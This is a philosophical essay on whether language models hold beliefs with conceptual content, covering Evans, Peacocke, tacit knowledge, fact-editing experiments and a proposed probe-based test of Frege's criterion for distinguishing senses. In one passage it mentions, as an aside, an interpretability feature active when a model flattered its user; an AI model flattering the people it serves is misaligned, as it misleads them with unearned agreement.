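To judge that the bakery is closed, a person presumably needs some idea of what a bakery is and what being closed means. Content is conceptual if it consists of concepts that the thinker possesses and can use in other thoughts. Gareth Evans expressed this idea in 1982 as the Generality Constraint, according to which anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. Someone who can think that the bakery is closed and that the pharmacy is crowded must therefore be able to think that the bakery is crowded. If she couldn't, her supposed thought about the bakery might be a single unstructured response to a locked door. A thinker who meets the constraint can combine ten concepts of places and ten of properties into a hundred such thoughts, while a system that merely stored responses would need a separate one for each.

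The constraint applies to thoughts, so a language model doesn't meet it just by writing a new sentence such as "the bakery is crowded". Whatever represents the bakery in one thought should appear again in the other and play the same role there. Existing probes that decode structured propositions, such as which person lives in which country, could help test this. Some philosophers would require more. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, cites Patrick Butlin's distinction between recombining representations when a stimulus prompts it and having a more substantial ability to represent. A model that combined "bakery" and "crowded" only when a prompt supplied both words might have only the weaker ability.

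Christopher Peacocke's 1992 theory connects concepts to judgment more directly, holding that to possess a concept is to be disposed to make certain judgments for certain reasons. A person has the concept "and" if she finds it compelling, without further argument, to infer "p and q" from p and q, and to infer each of its parts from "p and q". A person has the concept "red" partly because she is willing to judge that something is red when she sees it as red in normal conditions. On this theory, researchers can't establish that a model has concepts before asking whether it makes judgments, because its judgments are part of what gives it the concepts.

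To test for the concept "and", researchers could start with a probe's scores. If p scores 0.9 and q scores 0.8, the laws of probability require "p and q" to score between 0.7 and 0.8. But Peacocke's condition is about why the thinker makes the judgment, so researchers would also have to change the state for p and check whether the state for "p and q" changes with it. A model trained only on text seems to fail the condition for "red", since it has never seen anything. At most, it could use the word as people do when they defer to others who understand it better.

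Beliefs may not need a special kind of content, however. Evans and Peacocke both held that perception has nonconceptual content, since a person can see a precise shade of blue without having a concept of it. In 2000, Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out that this could be a claim about states or a claim about contents. The claim about states is that a person can have a perception without the concepts needed to describe its content, but can't have a belief without them. The claim about contents is that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. The example of the shade supports the claim about states, but doesn't show that the contents differ in kind. Jeff Speaks argued in 2005 that the standard arguments for nonconceptual content generally don't show this either. Robert Stalnaker, whose definition of belief is among the least demanding functional ones, goes further and treats the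 content of a belief as a set of ways the world might be, which has no concepts as parts.

If only the claim about states is right, researchers should test whether the model has the abilities that constitute having the concepts, rather than look for conceptual structure in the content of an activation. Chalmers's generalized attitudes are even more permissive, because they include a mouse's map-like representation of places, which isn't structured like a sentence. And if "conceptual" just means "having the kind of content that beliefs have", belief is conceptual by definition and the requirement excludes nothing.

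### From a feature to a concept

Beckmann and Queloz think that language models have something that works like concepts. They point to features, which are directions in activation space that a model has learned to use to distinguish inputs. Their main example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One of its features activated when the input named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or another language, or showed a picture of it. Its strongest activations were all for this bridge, which suggests that it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

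That answer is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but poor evidence that the model has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, because a person who has that concept can think about the bridge constantly without concluding that it is food. But researchers had pushed the feature outside its normal range, so the answer doesn't show how the model uses it in ordinary conditions. Wu similarly warns that amplifying the feature doesn't establish every inference one might expect about the bridge.

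Chalmers also worries that a feature might correspond to a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than to anything the model represents. Another feature in the same model was active when the model flattered its user, but a model, like a person, can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery. The method used to find these features is also uncertain. The researchers trained a second network to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a list of up to 34 million. Slightly under half of the items seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Beckmann and Queloz accept that researchers still debate whether this method finds features that the model uses.

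Wu grants that a representation is meaningful and that the system uses it, and asks what other abilities follow. Two systems could have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. If both then received reports about a different network, covering all fifteen possible connections between the places, one might build a new map while the other kept the old one. Before the reports arrived, the systems would have given identical answers to every question about the original map, so no test of how well they used that map could have shown which one could build a new one.

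Under Wu's framework, the model counts as recognising the bridge across different presentations and using this in its output, but not as being able to learn, from new examples, to tell one unfamiliar landmark from another. Wu leaves open whether possessing a concept requires that ability. It probably doesn't, since people acquire most of their concepts from others and may be poor at inventing new ones. A more serious gap, given Evans's constraint, is that recognising the bridge is not yet thinking anything about it that could be true or false. To judge that the bridge is orange, a model has to combine its feature for the bridge with another feature. Beckmann and Queloz themselves treat such connections as a further kind of understanding, which lets a model represent facts such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.

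Behavioural tests can supply some of the missing evidence. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) proposes that a model with a concept should respond to differences that affect whether the concept applies and ignore other differences. For example, it should ignore a time limit in the prompt that has no bearing on whether a rule covers a case. Extra reasoning didn't significantly change most models' judgments, which the paper interprets as a sign that the concept was already available. GPT-OSS and Sonnet showed small but significant changes. Stability alone would be weak evidence, because a fixed habit is also stable, but it is stronger evidence if the same model also changes its answer when a relevant detail changes.

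### Subdoxastic states and tacit knowledge

Probes may be detecting states that guide a model's processing without being beliefs. In 1978 Stephen Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief". His examples include the states that store a speaker's grammar, since most English speakers follow rules they couldn't state. Beliefs, by contrast, are usually available to consciousness and combine freely with one another in reasoning. Stich imagines someone whose language system uses a stored grammatical rule r, and who also believes that if r is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because her general reasoning has no access to r.

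Evans added that a belief can serve many projects. A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food will avoid it. A person who believes the food is poisonous might avoid it too, but she could also warn her family about it or give it to an enemy. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food, whereas the effect of the person's belief on her actions depends on what else she believes and wants.

It is unclear what consciousness would amount to in a language model, so the nearest substitute is what the model can report. In the strategic games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes generally read hidden facts about the game more accurately than the models stated them. The exception was Chameleon, where players have to infer a secret word. The paper attributes this to a different kind of probe, which compared the model's internal state with its stored representations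 of the possible words. It calls the probed states implicit beliefs, but we would also expect a subdoxastic state to carry information that the model fails to report. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models' statements, because training a probe on correct answers can make its readings more accurate than the model's own estimate.

Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge describes such states more precisely. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models using an imaginary network that names the city a landmark is in. The network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only if a common internal cause produces the answer "Paris" to all the prompts about the tower. It could instead have memorised a separate reply to each prompt, and its answers alone don't show which is the case. An intervention can distinguish the two,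 because changing a common cause would change all the answers about the tower, while changing one memorised connection would change only one.

Davies's other conditions are that the network's inputs and outputs have meaning, and that inputs with similar meanings share some property that sends them to the same internal process. He thought neural networks failed the last condition, because their activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding weakens this condition to require only that similar inputs have similar representations. This seems reasonable, but similarity comes in degrees, so tacit knowledge probably does too.

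Budding's evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to most paraphrases and did not affect most unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment is better evidence that a common cause exists than it is of where that cause is. Because Meng and colleagues edited the weights, their experiment bears on standing states.

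Budding doesn't claim that these states are beliefs. Philosophers who deny that tacit knowledge is belief point out that it may lack conceptual content and that people mostly use it for specific tasks, such as forming sentences. To test for conceptual content, researchers could edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then add a premise to the prompt: "If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the password is 'lantern'." A model that had acquired the belief should give the password without being told where the tower is. To test whether the edited state serves more than one purpose, they could compare the model's answers when it informs and when it misleads, as suggested earlier.

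Existing results are mixed. Chalmers reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome will advise someone who wants to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the model can use the new information in planning. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't produce "The Eiffel Tower", and the editing method seems to handle "Cheese" and "Fromage" separately, as if it had changed associations between words rather than a belief about things. The failure with the tower prompt isn't decisive, because a model that believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome might still name another of the city's towers. Asking whether the Eiffel Tower is one of Rome's landmarks would be a fairer test.

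Researchers could test a truth direction the same way, by shifting an activation along it and checking whether the model draws new conclusions from the altered claim. If the model drew none, the state would look subdoxastic at best.

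## Frege's criterion for telling senses apart, applied to a language model

A person can accept that the evening star is a planet while doubting that the morning star is, because the two names differ in sense. Frege's criterion is that two sentences have different senses if a rational person who understands both could accept one without accepting the other. Frege stated the idea several times from 1879 onwards, and his versions give different results in some cases.

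### Frege's versions and Evans's

In the *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, the book that founded modern logic, Frege had not yet separated sense from reference. He wrote instead of "conceptual content", the part of a sentence's meaning that matters for inference. Rodrigues (2024), in *Frege on the reference of sentences*, writes the test for it as follows. Sentences A and B have the same conceptual content if and only if, for every set of premises Γ and every conclusion C,

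Γ, A ⊢ C exactly when Γ, B ⊢ C,

where ⊢ stands for a correct inference. Frege's example pairs "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" with its passive version, which makes the Persians the subject. The two sentences differ slightly in emphasis, but whatever follows from one follows from the other.

The same book uses a different rule for names, under which two names have the same content if they pick out the same object. Rodrigues shows that the rules conflict. Aristotle wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics* and taught Alexander the Great, so the rule for names gives "The author of the *Nicomachean Ethics* was Greek" and "The tutor of Alexander the Great was Greek" the same content. The rule for sentences gives them different contents, because only the second sentence implies that Alexander had a Greek tutor.

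Combining the rules has a worse result in arithmetic, where it gives every true identity the same content. "0 is the predecessor of 1" has the same content as "1 is the successor of 0", because each states the other's relation in reverse. "The successor of 0" and "the predecessor of 2" both name 1, so we can swap them to get "1 is the predecessor of 2", then reverse that to get "2 is the successor of 1". Repeating these steps and making further swaps covers the remaining identities.

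Frege's 1892 essay "On Sense and Reference" distinguished a name's sense from the object it refers to. "The evening star is the evening star" is trivial, while "The evening star is the morning star" reports a discovery. If a name contributed only its object, the two sentences would be equally informative, so Frege concluded that a name also contributes a sense. He extended the point to sentences that aren't identities, such as the claim that the Sun lights up the morning star and the same claim about the evening star. A person unaware that both names refer to one planet, he wrote, "might hold the one thought to be true, the other false".

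In 1906 Frege suggested a purely logical test in a letter to the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Two sentences A and B express the same thought if logic alone derives a contradiction both from assuming that A is true and B false and from assuming the reverse. (Frege excluded sentences with logically self-evident parts.) This test still separates the two sentences about Venus, because logic alone can't prove that the evening star is the morning star. But it goes wrong in arithmetic. Frege thought that logic alone could prove arithmetic, yet in 1902 he had told Bertrand Russell that "2³ + 1" and "3²" differ in sense, since it takes a separate act of recognition to see that they name the same number. Schellenberg (2012), in *Sameness of Fregean sense*, rejects the logical test for this reason, arguing that it separates sense from what a person can recognise as true.

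In a manuscript from the same year, Frege returns to what people accept, calling two sentences "equipollent" if anyone who accepts one must straight away accept the other. He assumes that both are easy to grasp and that neither contains anything a reader would recognise as true just by understanding it. *Sense, reference, and computation* (Bentzen, 2020) extends this test to names. Two names share a sense if anyone who accepts a claim using one must immediately accept the same claim using the other. Bentzen adds that nobody has rigorously defined "immediately" here.

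Gareth Evans gave the criterion its best-known modern form in 1982: two thoughts are different if someone could coherently take different attitudes to them. He also warned against drawing distinctions so fine that no difference in attitude could depend on them. Branquinho points out in *On the Individuation of Fregean Propositions* that Evans's criterion applies only to attitudes held at the same time. A person who doubts on Monday what she accepts on Tuesday may have changed her mind about one thought.

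A truth probe could help test the versions of Frege's criterion that concern what a thinker accepts, since its score supposedly measures acceptance. To apply the 1879 version, researchers would instead have to check which conclusions a model draws from each sentence.

### Why a test for difference is not enough

Frege's criterion is that two sentences differ in sense if a person could accept one and doubt the other. Sentences that always get the same verdict can still differ in sense. Schellenberg's example is "An apple is an apple" and "If p, then p". Everyone who understands these sentences accepts both, but they plainly express different thoughts. People can also give different verdicts on sentences with the same sense. A person with a poor grasp of the word "steed" might accept "That is the horse ridden by the Queen" and hesitate over "That is the steed ridden by the Queen", though Frege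 counted the two as expressing the same thought.

Schellenberg therefore proposes two conditions for two sentences to have the same sense. First, anyone who understands both and takes one to be true or false must be rationally committed to giving the other the same truth value. Second, understanding one must be constitutively connected to understanding the other, which means roughly that grasping one is part of grasping the other. The first condition handles the "steed" case, because the confused speaker is still committed to the second sentence even though she doesn't accept it. The second handles the apple case. Both conditions are hard to test with a probe. A pair of probe scores may show what a model accepts, but not what it would be committed to accepting or how understanding one sentence depends on understanding the other.

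Even a test for when senses differ may need a condition for when they are the same. In *Individuating Fregean sense*, Speaks discusses an imagined ancient stargazer who doubts that the evening star is the morning star. She is considering her own copy of the sentence, so her doubts bear on ours only if the two copies have the same sense. Using the same words doesn't guarantee that they do. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Peter hears the name "Paderewski" once for a pianist and once for a statesman, and doesn't realise that they are one man. "Paderewski is Paderewski" could then be news to him. Speaks concludes that, on any plausible reading, the criterion implies nothing about actual sentences.

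One way to avoid the problem is to apply the criterion only when one ideal thinker considers the very sentences at issue. This restriction is severe for people but less so for a language model, because researchers can run the same text through the same weights and get the same activations as often as they like. Comparing different prompts is harder. Schüle (2024), who draws on Frege's and Russell's theories of meaning, explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a model represents a word differently in each context, as with "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". The words "the evening star" will therefore produce different activations in two prompts even if their sense is the same in both. So a sense would have to be something that many activations share, such as a direction or a region of activation space, rather than a single activation. To decide which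 activations belong together, we would again need a condition for sameness.

### Why belief needs more than reference

Suppose a woman accepts "The evening star is a planet" and doubts "The morning star is a planet". Asked to show her son a planet, she takes him outside after sunset rather than before dawn. Both names refer to Venus, so if her belief only connected Venus with the property of being a planet, she would both believe and doubt the same thing, and we couldn't explain why she prefers the evening. Whatever guides her choice must distinguish the two ways of thinking of Venus.

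Some philosophers, known as Millians, hold that a name means only the thing it names. They explain the difference between the two sentences in other ways, for example by what people usually use them to convey. But the woman acts differently in the evening and in the morning, so a Millian also has to suppose that something in her mind differs. Millians and Frege disagree about whether that difference is part of what she believes. On either view, if a probe finds a state that always responds to the two sentences in the same way, that state could not account for her behaviour.

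An astronomical database that files every fact about Venus under one catalogue number, and treats "the morning star" and "the evening star" as labels for that number, will always return the same answer for both names. An astronomer also gives the same answers, but only because she knows that the names refer to one planet. Her answers could have differed before she learned this, whereas the database can't store a claim about the evening star that isn't also about the morning star. To tell such cases apart, we have to look at a thinker who doesn't know that the names refer to the same thing.

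### The evening-star test

In the invented example, "The evening star is a planet" had the activation (1.2, 0.4) and a score of 1.5, for a probability of 0.82. Suppose that "The morning star is a planet" gives h = (0.3, 0.5). With the same probe, w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, so

w·h + b = 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4, and p = sigmoid(−0.4) ≈ 0.40.

The gap of 1.9 between the scores could arise because the model believes the first sentence and doubts the second, which would mean that it has two senses for Venus. The gap could also be noise from the wording, or arise because the model doesn't know that the evening star is the morning star.

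Explaining the gap by ignorance of the identity already assumes two senses, since someone with only one way of thinking of Venus would have no identity to be ignorant of. If the gap reflects coherent attitudes, the model must have two ways of thinking of the planet and either not know or not be using the fact that they concern the same thing. A model that states the identity when asked but still shows the gap is harder to assess, because it may be incoherent and Frege's criterion applies only to the attitudes of rational thinkers.

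To estimate the noise, researchers could reword each sentence without changing its sense, for example as "It is a planet, the evening star". Suppose such changes shift each score with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.42 (√2 × 0.3, if the shifts are independent), and a gap of 1.9 would be about 4.5 times that. If the standard deviation for each score were 1.0, the gap would be only about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the difference, which would be very weak evidence. This control depends on a judgment about which rewordings preserve sense, so Speaks's problem applies here too. It is therefore sensible to use changes that nearly everyone accepts as harmless, such as a change in word order, and to avoid debatable synonyms.

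In the next control, researchers add the identity "The evening star is the morning star" to the start of the prompt and score both sentences again. A rational thinker who hadn't known the identity should now give the two sentences about the same score, though not necessarily a high one, since she could just as reasonably give up the first claim as accept the second. Because any extra sentence might change the scores, another version of the prompt should contain the same names without the identity, such as "The evening star is as bright as the morning star". If the gap between the scores fell from 1.9 to 1.6 with that sentence and to 0.3 with the identity, about 1.3 of the reduction would be due to the identity itself. A further version could deny the identity, and the gap should then not close.

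Both sentences should also appear in a single prompt in at least some runs, because Evans's criterion concerns attitudes held at the same time. Their order should vary, since the model processes the second sentence with the first already in its context.

Venus is a poor choice for a real experiment. Large models have almost certainly been trained on text saying that the evening star is the morning star, so their probe scores for the two sentences may not differ. "Morning star" is also the name of a spiked club and a British newspaper, and if part of the activation represented one of those, the model wouldn't be treating the two sentences as being about the same thing. An invented case avoids both problems. Researchers could write a prompt saying that Marta Velen spent Tuesday in Bergen, then score that claim and "The treasurer of the chess club spent Tuesday in Bergen" before and after adding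 that Marta Velen is the treasurer. However, the model would be working from a story, so the probe might register what the text presents as true rather than what the model judges to be true.

Equal scores would not show that the senses are the same. The probe responds only to differences along w, so moving an activation at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. Adding (1, 2) to (1.2, 0.4), for instance, gives (2.2, 2.4), and

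2 × 2.2 − 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.5,

exactly the score we had before. The difference between the two ways of thinking of Venus could lie entirely in a direction like this one. A truth probe is therefore suited to finding differences in attitude, and any search for the senses themselves would need other probes.

### What models do with co-referring expressions

Nobody appears to have run this test in full on a current model. The closest probing study, from 2022, is about a related question concerning belief reports. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, because Lois doesn't know they are the same man. Philosophers call contexts like "Lois Lane believes" referentially opaque, because swapping names for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true.

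In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) built tens of thousands of sentence pairs that differed only in that one sentence used a name and the other used a description of the same thing. In "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", replacing the name with "the first person in space" can change the truth value, because she may know him only as a neighbour. In "He speaks Lao", replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" cannot change it. The researchers used only pairs for which the model could correctly complete a sentence identifying the name with the description, then trained a probe to classify each pair as equivalent or not.

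The probe was right every time for both GPT-2-XL and BERT-large. But it could have done this just by detecting verbs such as "wants", so Wu and colleagues joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Every sentence now contained both kinds of verb, and the right answer depended on which clause contained the swap. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, where guessing would give 50%. The GPT-2 probe classified 85.3% of the equivalent pairs correctly but only 15.5% of the others, so it answered "equivalent" about 85% of the time for both kinds of pair. This was consistent with a comparison that needed no training, in which the activations for the two sentences in a pair were about as similar after verbs that block the swap as after verbs that allow it.

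The same study trained models from scratch on an artificial language of logical formulas. When every expression had the same value wherever it appeared, a probe on the GPT-style model could tell with 98.8% accuracy whether two formulas had the same value. When the word for "not" could also change the value of symbols elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%. Wu and colleagues connect this result to names by proving that a language with opaque contexts can't give every expression a fixed meaning if the meanings of its sentences depend on the meanings of their parts. Opaque contexts may therefore be hard for models for the same reason as the altered formulas.

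These results are weak evidence about senses. A model could think of Gagarin in two ways and still not represent the rule that belief reports block substitution, just as a person can think of Venus in two ways without knowing any philosophy of language. Wu and colleagues expect that untrained people would often call such pairs equivalent. The models tested are also very old. Steele and colleagues found that capable recent models keep Anna's belief about a cup separate from its actual colour, which suggests that repeating the experiment might well give different results.

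Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested answers instead of activations. They asked GPT-3.5 questions, had it paraphrase each one or translate it from English into another language, and then asked it the new versions. They measured consistency as the share of questions for which the two answers matched, whether or not they were correct. If the model names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German, it is consistent but wrong, since the capital is Rabat. Using the model's own versions ruled out a mismatch between the model and the researchers over which wordings had the same meaning, provided the model was good at paraphrasing and translating. The researchers checked that separately.

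Ohmer and colleagues found many inconsistencies, even when the task was to restate a simple fact, and their further analysis suggested that the model's understanding of a task depended on how the question presented it. They call the versions of a question "senses" but acknowledge that they use the word loosely, since for Frege a paraphrase may well have the same sense as the original. A person who knows she has just rephrased a question should answer both versions alike. If she doesn't, she is more likely to be confused than to have a second way of thinking about the subject. For the evening-star test, the study is mainly a warning about noise. Harmless rewordings can change the answers of a model like GPT-3.5, so a difference between its answers about Venus under two names would have to be large to count as evidence of different senses. The version they tested dates from June 2023, and newer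 models may be more consistent.

### Whether edited facts follow words or things

Researchers who edit facts in a model's weights have looked at co-referring names for practical reasons. If an edit changes what the model holds about a thing, the change should appear under every name the model knows for it. The edits that treated "Cheese" and "Fromage" separately don't meet this standard, since a bilingual person who learned something new about cheese would not need to learn it again about *fromage*.

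The edits also don't work in both directions, according to *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post about the method that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. This may be why the edited model didn't complete the earlier prompt about Rome's tower. In Frege's terms, this failure is more basic than the one with cheese. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome contains the Eiffel Tower" are related like his two sentences about Plataea, so by the 1879 test they have the same content, and nobody who understood both could coherently accept only one. A difference in sense therefore can't explain the failure. The failure suggests that the edit changed what follows certain words, though the cause could be a defect in the editing method and not in how the model stores facts it learned in training.

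A standard test now checks whether an edit made using one name for a subject carries over to the subject's other names. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls this subject aliasing, and *UniEdit* (2025) and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) include it among their criteria. In the example from *The Anatomy of an Edit*, researchers edit the model to give a different sibling for the musician Prince, then ask the same question using his full name, Prince Rogers Nelson. The edit passes if the model names the new sibling.

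The test has two weaknesses as evidence about belief. The full name contains the word "Prince", so an edit tied to that word could pass without involving any thought about the man. Failure is also ambiguous, because a perfectly rational person who didn't know that Prince was Prince Rogers Nelson would fail too. Researchers should first check that the unedited model knows the two names refer to the same man, and then see whether stating this in the prompt makes the edit carry over.

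Another test in the same set seems better suited to Frege's question. After the edit, researchers ask the model for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The founder was Prince, but this description shares no words with his name and presents him in a different way. If the model gives the new sibling, it has combined the edited fact with the fact that Prince founded the label, as someone who believed the edited fact should be able to do. UniEdit also tests whether the model can reverse the edited fact and get from the new answer back to the subject of the edit.

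### Looking for sense and reference separately

Truth probes and edits both start from particular sentences. In *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, Paperno (2026) looks more directly for sense and reference in activations. The paper uses Paperno's study with Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt of models that process both images and text. The models had to say, for example, whether a red circle was to the left or right of a blue square. The researchers either swapped the objects in the scene or swapped their roles in the question, so that the models had to say where the blue square was relative to the red circle. Both changes reverse the right answer, but only the first changes the scene.

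To isolate position, the researchers took the activation at each mention of an object, subtracted the average for objects of the same kind, such as all red circles, and averaged the remainders for each position. Adding the difference between two of these position vectors to the tokens that named the objects flipped the model's answer in up to 75–94% of cases. Random vectors had far weaker effects. For role, they compared activations for the same object when the question asked where it was and when it served as the landmark. Shifting the activations toward the wrong role made the right answer less likely, and shifting them toward the right role helped somewhat. The language-only part of one model answered 44.3% of questions consistently after the roles were reversed, up from 31.2%, but the gain was only about one percentage point when the full model used images.

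Paperno interprets position as a property of the referent, because it changes with the scene, and role as a component of sense, because it changes with the description. The experiment shows that researchers can decode and alter the two separately, at least in three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and for four spatial relations. It is less clear that role has much to do with sense. "The circle is left of the square" and "The square is right of the circle" give the objects opposite roles, but each sentence follows from the other, and anyone who understood both would accept both or neither. The difference resembles the change of emphasis that Frege set aside in his example about the Greeks and Persians. A difference in sense would require two ways of picking out one object, such as "the red circle" and "the shape nearest the door", which a person could understand without realizing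 that they pick out the same object.

Working out what a description refers to is a separate skill. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) treats sense as the concept or procedure that determines a reference, and notes that a model could produce the right procedure without being able to find what it leads to, or the reverse. It found that current models can work out whom a description built from a chain of personal relations picks out, but not especially well. This affects which descriptions are suitable for the evening-star test. If a model can't work out that "the treasurer of the chess club" refers to Marta Velen even when the prompt says so, a gap between the two sentences is evidence about its reasoning rather than its senses.

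Paperno also proposes an experiment that comes closer to varying the sense while keeping the referent fixed. The model would describe the same red circle in two scenes, one where "the circle" is enough to identify it and one where a second circle of a different colour makes "the red circle" necessary. Researchers could read the activations layer by layer to check whether the model chooses the object before the description, or both together. The experiment would not involve accepting or doubting anything, so it could reveal different ways of presenting an object but not whether the model can believe something under one of them and doubt it under another.

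## The objection that the criterion is trivially met

Suppose a model gave clearly different scores to the two sentences about Venus. A sceptic could reply that almost any system would treat two different sentences differently, so the result is not evidence about belief. The same complaint applies to functional roles that almost any system could fill. No published text appears to make this objection to beliefs in language models in full. The version here is a reconstruction from separate debates about synonyms, Frege's logic and whether a rock can run a computer program. Its parts need separate answers, since some critics think the criterion draws too many distinctions and others think it draws too few.

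### Doubting synonyms

In 1950 Benson Mates described a way to show that almost any two expressions differ in sense by Frege's criterion. The logician Alonzo Church later illustrated it with "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days". Nobody doubts that whoever believes the holiday lasts a fortnight believes that it lasts a fortnight. But someone, perhaps a philosopher with an unusual theory of belief, might doubt that whoever believes the holiday lasts a fortnight believes that it lasts a period of fourteen days. The two claims therefore differ in sense. Frege held that the sense of a sentence depends on the senses of its parts, and the claims differ in only one expression, so "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" must differ in sense.

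Church replied in 1954 that the philosopher is doubting only a fact about English. German has no single word for a fortnight, so both claims translate into the same German sentence.

Saul Kripke's 1979 puzzle is harder to dismiss in this way. Pierre, who lives in France and has read about London, accepts "Londres est jolie". He then moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without a dictionary, and accepts "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that the two names refer to the same city. Pierre is rational and seems to understand both languages, yet he accepts a French sentence and rejects its standard English translation. Kripke's case of Peter and Paderewski raises the same problem with only one name. Kripke thought our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs comes under great strain in such cases and may break down. He did not conclude that "London" and "Londres"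 differ in sense.

If every difference in verdict counted as a difference in sense, language models would meet the criterion automatically, because they compute different activations for almost any two wordings. A program that accepts only sentences with an odd number of vowels would meet it too. It accepts "The evening star is a planet", which has nine vowels, and rejects "The morning star is a planet", which has eight.

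The natural reply is that Frege's criterion covers only thinkers who understand both sentences. In 1906, Frege assumed that the sentences were easy to grasp. Hawkins (2022), in *Frege’s Epistemic Criterion of Thought Individuation*, argues for restricting the criterion to people who grasp both sentences, rather than to sentences that everyone grasps. A child may accept "Sweeties are yummy" and have no view on "Confectionary is delectable". But excluding every sentence that somebody fails to grasp would exclude the first one too, since many Germans speak no English.

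He also changes the test from accepting a sentence to judging whether it is true. Nobody accepts "Dogs read philosophy" or "Cats read philosophy", so there would be no counterexample under a test based on acceptance, and the two would count as the same thought.

Requiring understanding excludes the vowel counter, but the requirement can be too strong or too weak. If understanding "the evening star" included knowing that it is the morning star, nobody could understand both names and doubt the identity, so Frege's example would be impossible. If understanding required only the ability to use the words in a sentence, someone who had half learned "fortnight" would count as understanding it. An intermediate standard seems workable for models. Researchers could check that a model explains each expression correctly and uses it in simple inferences, without requiring it to know that both expressions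 refer to the same thing. That would leave Pierre's case unsolved, but such cases arise for people too, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs.

### Logically equivalent sentences

Frege's inferential test of 1879 can have the opposite fault. If "correct inference" means logical consequence, all logical truths have the same content. Suppose A and B are both logical truths. Adding either one to a set of premises Γ makes no difference to what follows, because logic already provides it. So for every conclusion C,

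Γ, A ⊢ C exactly when Γ ⊢ C, and Γ ⊢ C exactly when Γ, B ⊢ C.

Frege believed that arithmetic was part of logic. Rodrigues observes that all arithmetical truths would then have the same content, which Frege would not have accepted. If they did, a model that believed that 2 + 2 = 4 would also believe that the thousandth prime number is 7,919, and it would believe every theorem that nobody has yet proved.

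This makes mathematical beliefs too easy to attribute and also creates contradictions. If a probe gave 0.95 to "2 + 2 = 4" and 0.30 to the sentence about the prime, the model would count as both accepting and rejecting the same content. A criterion this coarse would therefore misdescribe most thinkers, including humans.

Rodrigues points out that Frege must have meant something other than logical consequence in the modern sense, because logic alone has no rule connecting "defeated" with "was defeated by" and so can't establish that "The Greeks defeated the Persians" is equivalent to its passive version. Frege's logical test of 1906 is also too coarse for arithmetic, as already mentioned. Hawkins adds that it is too fine elsewhere, since it separates "This dog howled" from "This cur howled" unless we have already decided that "dog" and "cur" share a sense. He concludes that logical consequence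 can't identify senses because it depends only on signs and what they refer to. On Frege's view, "the morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same object but differ in sense, while "this horse" and "this nag" share both object and sense.

If we instead counted only the inferences that a thinker makes immediately, the result would depend on what that person happens to know. Anyone who accepts "216 + 216 = 432" will probably accept "216 × 2 = 432" at once, and anyone who knows some chemistry will go straight from "Water is a solvent" to "H₂O is a solvent", although it took a discovery to connect them. Hawkins proposes that two sentences express the same thought if it is trivial that one is true if and only if the other is, where a trivial judgment adds nothing to anyone's knowledge. (This use of "trivial" is unrelated to the triviality objection.) We learn nothing by going from "This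 female fox is hungry" to "This vixen is hungry", because the inference only applies the definition of "vixen". Mathematicians, by contrast, wanted a proof that the order of addition makes no difference.

This proposal is hard to apply to a language model. A pre-trained model learns both the definition of "vixen" and the composition of water from text, and it isn't clear what in the model would mark the first as a definition and the second as a discovery. Researchers could still make a more limited claim, such as that a model treats two sentences alike across 200 specified inferences. A single failure could refute that claim, so it isn't trivial.

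### Beliefs that the criterion takes for granted

Michael Beaney objected in 1996 that the 1906 criterion is circular. If the content a person accepts just is the thought, asking whether accepting one sentence involves accepting another amounts to asking whether the two sentences express the same thought. Mark Textor replied that a sentence's content also includes what Frege called colouring, such as the contempt in "cur". Hawkins thinks the problem remains. If people judge the thought after setting the colouring aside, they must already be able to separate the two, which is what the criterion was meant to help them do. If they judge the whole content, two quick judgments may concern different thoughts, as with the sums about 216.

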